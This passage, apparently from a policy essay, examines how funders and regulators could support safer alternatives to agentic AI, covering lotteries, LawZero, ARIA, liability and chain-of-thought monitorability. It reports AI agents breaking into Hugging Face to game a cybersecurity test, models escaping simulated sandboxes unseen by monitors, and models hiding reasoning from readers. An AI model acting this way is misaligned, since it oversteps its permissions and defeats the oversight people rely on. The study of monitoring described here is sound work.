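The dilemma disappears if somebody can check effort. The community can then pay everyone who does the work the same amount, whatever comes of it. Output reaches 0.25, and researchers are better off than under any scheme that pays for results. This holds even if nobody can see how risky a project is, because a fixed salary removes the reason to avoid long shots. (It doesn't supply a reason to choose them, so somebody still has to set the direction.)

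Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects whether a result is publishable, not how good it is. A second numerical example without that restriction gives the same answer, but they have no general proof. They also assume that all researchers are identical and attempt one project each, whereas a real researcher can pursue a few safe projects alongside a risky one.

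### Success that students can't repeat

Long-shot research also has to survive as new laboratories replace old ones. In O'Connor's simulations, where successful laboratories train the heads of new ones, it sometimes survives surprisingly well. In one set of runs, a success earned a risk-taking laboratory 10 units of credit and a cautious one 1 unit. Risk-taking laboratories averaged about 0.5 units a round and cautious ones 0.8, yet each kind took over the simulated community equally often because the best risk-taking laboratories could earn 1.8.

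The result depends on whether students inherit their teacher's chance of success. When a success earned 7 units, cautious laboratories tended to win if risk-takers' students had to find new gambles with unrelated odds. Risk-taking spread more often if students kept their teacher's success rate. For example, a student of someone who documents salamanders can document more salamanders, but Einstein's students couldn't count on repeating his success.

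Larger rewards may therefore not be enough, and a funder should also ask what other people could use if a gamble succeeds. AI research has an advantage here because other groups can copy a training method, a data set or a working model. A safer paradigm is more likely to outlast its founders if they publish these than if progress depends on one scientist's judgement.

### Which remedy fits which obstacle

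Reserved grants pay for tests that no laboratory would run at its own expense, so they address the free-rider problem that Kummerfeld and Zollman identified, but they don't protect anyone's career after the grant ends. Gross and Bergstrom note that funders with special programmes for risky research still ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, which penalises people whose last risky project failed. This may be a reasonable compromise, since outputs are all the funder can verify, but Holman and Bruner warn that it also favours people who built their records with the help of company money.

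Funding lotteries are a response to unreliable judgement. In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018), Shaw argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume someone can predict what future research will contain. Shaw doubts this and proposes allocating funds by lottery. One reason for doubt is that even improved refereeing systems reach a reliability of only 0.47, below the usual standard of 0.8 to 0.9. Shahar Avin reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by simulating a central funder on a landscape of research approaches. On large landscapes, funding schemes that included some random choice did significantly better than peer review.

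A funder using a lottery would usually reject weak proposals first, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 40 proposals remain, there is money for ten, and four of the 40 concern the same neglected approach. A panel that slightly prefers mainstream work might fund none of the four. A lottery has a 70 per cent chance of funding at least one of them, but about a 1 in 435 chance of funding all four. It therefore works well for supporting many inexpensive ideas but poorly for building up a single approach that needs a critical mass. The initial screening can also preserve the reviewers' existing biases.

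Prizes could make up for the lower credit that safety results earn, but they are an expensive way to persuade individuals. Suppose a researcher can choose between an 80 per cent chance of earning 1 unit and a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize. A community that cares only about the average reward would find the two options equally good if the prize were 8 units. A researcher who values rewards by their square root, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model, would need a prize of 64 units. An organisation that runs many projects can offset losses on some with wins on others, so a prize aimed at organisations could be much smaller. In either case the judges must recognise success, which is harder for safety than for capability.

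**Long-term laboratories** make effort visible, because a director can see who is working, and there is some evidence that this helps. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary US government grants. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of work. However, the institute chooses people for their promise, and statistical matching may not fully correct for that. Britain is also putting £60 million into AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

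Public computing helps universities with the cost of large training runs, which none of the other remedies solves. Canada's 2024 computing strategy set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and, separately, C$240 million for Cohere, a commercial developer of language models (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). In April 2026 Canada launched a programme to build large-scale public infrastructure for researchers and innovators (Torys, *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, 2026). The chip maker NVIDIA has promised British safety researchers computing worth US$50 million a year for five years (Radar Digital, *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*). But researchers can use the same chips to train agents, so the effect on alternatives depends on who awards the computing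 time and by what criteria.

### Measures that would help but shouldn't be used

Wu and O'Connor assess the modelling literature's methods for keeping a field varied, considering practicality and ethics as well as effectiveness. Their judgements fall into clear groups, though they don't rank the methods strictly.

| Measure | Judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Funders coordinate, set aside smaller sums for less promising work and protect the laboratories that do it | Promising | Comes closest to how a well-informed gambler would explore |
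| Companies must share their research, perhaps after a delay | Promising | Gives everyone else the evidence, though companies might do less research |
| Science recruits people from more varied backgrounds and promotes the work of those it has overlooked | Promising | Carries little risk and is worth doing anyway |
| Scientists communicate less | Rejected as a general policy | Wastes useful evidence and is hard to enforce |
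| Scientists become more stubborn or more biased towards their own theories | Not recommended | Hard to control, and can divide a field permanently |
| Dominant groups go on ignoring marginalised colleagues | Unethical | Wrongs the people they ignore, even though it can delay consensus |

Wu and O'Connor allow for temporarily isolating research teams from each other. Four teams working with the Event Horizon Telescope each used a different method to produce an image of the same black hole, and compared the images only afterwards. A funder could do the same for a safer paradigm by paying two teams to test one design separately, so that a mistake by either team would be less likely to end the work.

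Wu and O'Connor's favoured measure, coordination between funders, has limited reach in AI because it doesn't bind companies. They note that businesses pay for 72 per cent of all research and development in the United States. Coordination also disadvantages the people who take the less promising projects, since they are less likely to discover anything, and Wu and O'Connor think that funders should compensate them. Wu and O'Connor also suggest that funders might cut support for fringe research when the evidence is already clear, as it is that human activity is warming the planet.

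### LawZero

LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 staff and about $30 million, enough to operate for roughly 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A grant from the Gates Foundation raised its total funding past $35 million that August, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources.

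In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum for LawZero, up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). LawZero will use it to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers and set up dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). If LawZero received the full amount and spread it over five years, it would have a little over US$40 million a year, about twice its annual budget at launch.

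LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". This will be harder now that two governments, Canada and Germany, are providing most of its money. When they signed a declaration on AI in February 2026, their ministers mainly emphasised economic strength and less dependence on foreign technology, and listed safe-by-design AI as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Governments with those aims could lose patience with a laboratory that spends years on a predictor and has nothing to sell. Another backer, NVIDIA, earns money from companies that train agents. There is no sign that any of these backers has changed LawZero's research, and having several with different interests is probably safer than depending on one.

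LawZero's main result so far is the mathematical safety case, which contains unmeasured quantities and lacks an algorithm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems. This is understandable, because guardrails already have customers, but it means that only part of LawZero's budget is going into replacing agents. The Gates Foundation grant may be closer to that purpose, since LawZero's announcement of the grant mentioned scientific research and drug discovery as uses for the technology.

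### Safeguarded AI and a change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds long-shot research, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, directed it. The plan was to build mathematical tools for describing the world and stating safety requirements, train AI systems to use those tools, and test the results in real industries.

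In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple had concluded that ARIA would probably not have selected any team, because frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway. Dalrymple recalls in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the agency's chief technology officer then asked why they didn't stop at once. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also drops the goal of early international agreement about a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI's work before anyone used it, and shifts the focus to making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on mathematical assurance and cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann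 has taken over from Dalrymple, who is now an adviser.

The decision was sensible and unusually prompt, but it made the programme a weaker hedge. The programme now relies on frontier companies for models that can write proofs, and those companies use agentic RL. Proof checkers limit the danger, since they can verify a proof no matter who or what wrote it. The dependence matters more if the same models also write the world model and the safety specification, because no checker can establish that those are complete.

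ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to keep that role while working for Anthropic. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter to the government from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, calls this a clear conflict of interest. The letter doesn't claim that the appointment affected any grant, and ARIA had cancelled the machine learning work ten months earlier. Still, an agency that decides whether to fund alternatives to the leading companies' methods would be more credible if its chair didn't work for one of those companies.

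### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute instead spread its money widely. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and several partners, including Canada. Canada described its contribution as an investment in both safer AI and economic growth (Government of Canada, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with some 60 projects chosen in eight countries. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

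That comes to at most £450,000 per project, enough to pay a few researchers for about two years. The projects draw on fields from complexity theory to cognitive science, so the fund may well find ideas that a single laboratory would miss. But most of them concern how to understand, control or oversee advanced AI in general, and few propose a new way to build it. If one of the 60 produced a promising new approach, the researchers would need a much larger funder for the next stage. The grants are too recent to judge by their results.

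### Does any of them reach critical mass?

The amounts below are in US dollars, rounded.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to $215 million |
| Safeguarded AI | $80 million |
| The Alignment Project | $35 million |
| Cohere, from Canada | $170 million |
| Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence, first funding round | $1,030 million |
| RL environments, one year, as Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed | Over $1,000 million |

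The three safety efforts' combined funding is about a third of what LeCun's company raised before it was three months old, a sum reported in Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The comparison slightly overstates the funding for alternatives, since part of the safety efforts' money goes to making agents safer.

LawZero can probably now afford to test its training method on a modest scale, which its original 15 people could not have done for long. It is very unlikely to match the leading agents, whose developers can spend several times its entire government commitment on one part of training in one year. LawZero could still reach critical mass in Kitcher's sense if its results persuaded others to join. A good sign would be independent groups training their own predictors on contextualised data, without funding from LawZero, because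 they expected to gain from it.

### Funders who think alike

A field can depend too much on its donors as well as on companies. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied AI safety's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They describe overlapping communities with roots in the study of threats to human survival and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In their account, large amounts of money help recruitment and research in these communities reinforce each other. If a few philanthropists from the same circles also choose which safety research to support, they too could make the field more uniform, because an approach that none of them liked would have few other sources of funding.

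LawZero's first donors fit this description fairly well. Besides Jaan Tallinn, they included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). But they paid for an alternative that companies had neglected, and governments followed only later. The largest group in Arb Research's count works on iterative alignment, which companies have commercial reasons to fund. Philanthropists may well narrow the range of safety research, but they aren't the main reason so much of it concerns mainstream models.

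A shared outlook does more harm when nobody checks the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field whose claims people may rely on to prevent disasters. Donors could help fairly cheaply by reserving part of each large grant for a critical test by people outside their usual circle.

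### When to stop

The philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos argued about whether a struggling theory should have a time limit. Shaw recounts that Feyerabend thought the reason for giving a theory time to develop applies just as well at every later stage. This is a fair point about what scientists may believe or pursue, but it is little help to a funder, because the same money could be spent on another neglected approach.

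A simple calculation gives a better rule. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a chance $p$ of being workable, and pays for it in stages that each end in a test. A workable approach fails a test with probability $f$, and an unworkable one always fails. After $k$ failures, the chance that the approach is workable is

$$p_k = \frac{p f^k}{p f^k + 1 - p}$$

Another stage is worth funding if $p_k(1-f)V > C$, where $V$ is the value of passing and $C$ is the cost of the stage. If $p = 0.2$, $f = 0.5$, $V$ is £500 million and $C$ is £20 million, the first stage has an expected value of £50 million. After one failure, the next stage is worth £28 million. After two, it is worth £15 million, which is less than it costs, so the funder should stop. A funder who started with more confidence in the approach could reasonably continue for longer, which is one advantage of having funders who disagree.

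A funder can have good reason to stop supporting a project that hasn't failed. ARIA's two reasons for changing course both lowered $V$. The machine learning team would have added less if companies were about to produce the same abilities, and a gatekeeper is worth less if countries won't agree to use one. A funder should also stop if a supposedly safer system turns out to have the hazards it was meant to avoid, even if it performs well.

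The choice of test matters as much as the number of failures. If a funder required LawZero to match the best agents within two years, even a sound version of Scientist AI would almost certainly fail, and the funder would learn almost nothing from the failure. A fairer test would be to train a predictor on contextualised data and an ordinary model of the same size on the same underlying text, then compare how well each separates what is true from what people tend to claim. Outsiders should choose the questions, including some from subjects with few settled facts, where the safety case is weakest. If the predictor showed no advantage at several sizes, funders would have good grounds for ending large-scale support.

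A poor result for one component alone would be weaker evidence. Failed approaches can revive, as RL agents did, so a funder who ends a programme should still pay to publish the code, the data and a full account of what went wrong, and perhaps to keep two or three people working on the problem. In the example above, that might cost £1 million a year, compared with £20 million for another stage.

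## Rules and agreements that change which approach pays

Laws and agreements can give companies a reason to use an alternative approach to AI by changing what each approach costs or earns. A grant can fund research on an alternative for years without giving any company that reason. Some rules treat every approach alike, such as a law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems do, and leave developers to work out which approach complies most cheaply. Others single out one design choice, such as a ban on models that reason in a form nobody can read. A rule of this kind works only if legislators already know which design is safer.

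### Making developers pay, or prove

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent would earn its developer $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. A safer system would earn $4 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the same damage. A developer liable for all the damage could expect to lose $10 billion on the agent and make $2 billion on the safer system, so it would move its money and engineers to the safer system. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it owns $200 billion, its expected payments for damage fall to $2 billion for the agent and $0.2 billion for the safer system. It could then expect to make $8 billion on the agent and only $3.8 billion on the safer system.

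Liability therefore gives companies a good reason to prevent deleted files and stolen data, but a weak one to prevent catastrophes. It also depends on whether a court can establish what an AI system did and why. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They wrote it after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

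Where the law requires a safety case, a developer must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough before releasing it. The effect on research depends on the standard of proof. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the law demanded such assurance, nobody could release a system, including LawZero, whose mathematical bound still contains unmeasured numbers. Accepting good test scores instead would change little, because the best agents already have them.

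A standard between these extremes could change how a lot of money is spent. If a company expects to earn $500 million a month from an agent but can't release it without a safety case, it should be willing to pay nearly that much for each month sooner that a new method lets it release the agent. But it might spend the money on better monitoring for agents rather than on a new paradigm.

Existing rules mostly don't work this way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Disclosure helps outsiders compare companies, but it doesn't by itself keep a hazardous product off the market. At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety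 Accord*, 2026).

One objection to stricter laws is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the laws meant to restrain them to suit themselves. This matters for alternatives because their developers are usually small. A $20 million safety case adds 0.4 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion model, but would use almost half of LawZero's likely annual budget. An exemption for small models would protect early research, but developers would then face the full cost just when they were trying to show that an alternative works at scale. A government that wanted alternatives to survive could pay for their safety cases, which would cost far less than the training runs.

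### Buying time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

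Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted the government involved. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. The models of racing suggest that tools for checking what competitors are doing would reduce this disadvantage.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes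 a 14-day version on itself.

A rough calculation suggests that a 90-day wait would leave a slower but safer paradigm with less catching up to do. METR's time horizons for AI agents now double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a new generation of agents takes six months to build, and the wait stretches this to nine. If each generation brings the same improvement as before, horizons would double every 5.4 months. After two years, they would be about 22 times as long, instead of about 100 times. The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait.

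Extra time doesn't help an approach that nobody is working on. In the same example, agents improve by 3.3 doublings a year without the wait and 2.2 with it. The table shows how quickly the gap between agents and the safer system would change if the safer system lacked the money to improve, and if it had enough to improve by 2.5 doublings a year.

| | No wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer system unfunded** | Gap grows by 3.3 doublings a year | Gap grows by 2.2 |
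| **Safer system funded** | Gap grows by 0.8 | Gap shrinks by 0.3 |

With these numbers, the safer system can catch up only with both the wait and the funding. Similarly, economists found that a tax on dirty energy works best alongside a subsidy for clean research.

A wait doesn't lead anyone to switch to an alternative either, because a company can spend it building new training environments, improving its monitoring and selling the model it already has. Legislators could connect the two goals by charging frontier developers a fee that funds work on other paradigms. They could also shorten the wait for any system with an unusually strong safety case. In a close race, a 90-day head start would be very valuable, so companies would have a commercial reason to look for methods whose safety is easier to demonstrate.

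The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals abroad won't. If a country's companies are nine months ahead and lose three months with each generation, their lead is gone after three generations unless the rival also waits. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants both export controls and coordination with China. The objection is much weaker against subsidies for a safer paradigm, which don't reduce a country's lead in agents unless they draw on the same scarce people and chips.

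Britain hopes to get international agreement through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. These aims don't favour any one approach to building AI, and their effect will depend on the technical standards that AISI is drafting. Britain has also budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, none of which is a new way to build AI.

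Strict rules look hard to agree on. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed a light-touch American framework in September 2026. Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any American law must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

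### Rules about one design

A rule about a particular design can shift effort faster. Suppose a law forbade training on any reward that arrives more than ten steps after the action it reinforces. Agent developers would need something like MONA, in which an overseer judges each step. Companies would hire people who can build good overseers, and suppliers of long training environments would lose customers.

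Developers would also look for ways around it. They could merge fifty short actions into ten long ones. They could also train their own model to imitate records of successful runs by an agent trained in another country. This would be legal because imitation involves no reward, but the new model might pick up the agent's bad habits along with its skills.

Rules of this kind can also entrench today's methods. The US nuclear regulator wrote many of its licensing requirements for light-water reactors, so developers of other reactors had to explain why requirements about water cooling shouldn't apply to them. In 2019, after light-water reactors had dominated the industry for half a century, Congress told the regulator to write a framework that would suit any technology.

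The same thing could happen with a law that required every advanced AI system to write out its reasoning. Scientist AI might comply, since its design already calls for reasoning in natural-language statements, but guaranteed safe AI relies on proofs. The law would ban a system with a sound proof but no written reasoning, and allow an agent whose written reasoning was readable but misleading. Legislators could avoid this by also accepting other evidence at least as strong as readable reasoning, though somebody would have to decide what qualifies.

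### The attempt to keep reasoning readable

Developers have tried harder to preserve readable reasoning by agreement than any other design choice. Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read these steps and intervene if the model appears to be planning something harmful. This makes agents safer without replacing agentic RL. But a model that does more of its reasoning internally, in calculations nobody can read, may be faster or more capable.

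In July 2025, researchers from competing companies, universities and government bodies jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Monitoring that reasoning misses some misbehaviour, as do all other known oversight methods, and the researchers recommend using it alongside them. They also recommend that developers consider how their design decisions affect how well reasoning can be monitored. Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki signed the paper.

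The paper only made recommendations, so every company remained free to choose a less readable design. It also asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers file that report with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI has some reason of its own to keep reasoning readable, because its safety cases rely on monitorability.

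In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what their written reasoning contained, even when told to. This was encouraging because such a model will struggle to hide a plan from someone reading its reasoning. But in September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

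AISI measured the change by giving models mathematics problems and not letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

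In another of AISI's tests, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but it still refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions therefore still helps, but it is becoming less dependable, as is monitoring written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

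The causes make this hard to regulate. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that RL and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its written reasoning. Some changes to a network's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning. So does a lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well pretraining has worked:

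$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

$p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$th word of a text before receiving it. A model that always gave ten possible words a probability of 1/10 each would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Wang and colleagues caution that unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

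A regulator could in principle restrict an architecture, such as the one Astra reportedly uses, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing each word (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). But every developer of language models wants lower perplexity, and a rule against lowering it would be a rule against better pretraining. The danger that models will reason well without writing anything down doesn't come only from agentic RL, so a paradigm that dropped RL but kept large-scale pretraining could still produce it. draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' unwritten abilities change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. That would show outsiders how much harder to read each advance makes the models' reasoning, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to stop lowering perplexity.

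Developers may be able to restore some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning $c$ that is informative about its own output $y$. They measure this by mutual information, which in its standard form is

$$I(C;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}\right]$$

If seeing the model's reasoning raises the chance a reader gives its answer from 25 to 90 per cent, the reasoning supplied about 1.8 bits of information. This training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, so it avoids directly teaching the model to fool the monitor. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, and it helped with all three. These were research models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on one as capable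 as Astra. If it does work there, developers can make their models' reasoning more readable if they put in the effort, and a safety-case rule could give them a reason to do so.

### Asilomar and the weakened bacteria

Biologists once went further and made safer organisms a condition of doing the research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger, including secure laboratories and bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

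In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules requiring many experiments with mammalian DNA to use a weakened strain of bacteria. No more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama had been building such a strain. Theirs, χ1776, needed chemicals that aren't present in the human gut, and bile killed it. In early versions, cells that should have burst survived by making a protective coat, so the team had to remove that ability too.

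This delay helped the alternative, because people who wanted to do the restricted experiments needed somebody to finish the strain. Amodei's wait would end after 60 to 90 days whether or not anyone had built something safer.

The rules also favored some methods over others in ways their writers hadn't planned. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, Walter Gilbert's Harvard group had to work in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England because of restrictions on human DNA. The young company Genentech and its partners avoided most of the restrictions by building the gene chemically, and they succeeded first, in 1978.

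Enforcement was fairly simple because the NIH paid for much of the American research and could withdraw its grants, local committees reviewed experiments, and published papers described the strains and DNA that researchers had used. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, discovered that it had cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one.

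The rules didn't halt research in the field either, and the NIH relaxed them from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that the danger was much smaller than people had feared. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a research community can adopt a safer platform, but not that doing so prevented a disaster.

AI lacks most of the conditions that made this possible.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
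|---|---|---|
| Someone who can withhold permission | A public agency that paid for much of the work | Companies pay for their own training |
| A substitute that does the job | Weakened strains could carry the same genes, though they were hard to grow | Predictors can't yet do most of an agent's work |
| A clear test | Survival below one cell in 100 million | Imperfect measures, such as the hardest problem solved without written working |
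| Visible methods | Published papers described them | Companies keep many design details private |
| Low commercial stakes | Hardly any industry yet | Companies have already invested heavily |

The missing test may be the easiest of these to supply. A rule could set a threshold on AISI's measure of unwritten reasoning, above which a developer would have to provide other evidence of safety. The missing substitute is harder to supply, because a biologist who switched to χ1776 could still do the intended experiment, but a company that switched from agents to Scientist AI would have to give up much of its product.

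Instead of grants like the NIH's, a government could use its own contracts, or licences to release a model, to require readable reasoning. Licences would need a new law, while a government could add the requirement to its contracts much sooner. But a company might then keep one readable model for the government and sell a more capable, less readable one to everyone else.
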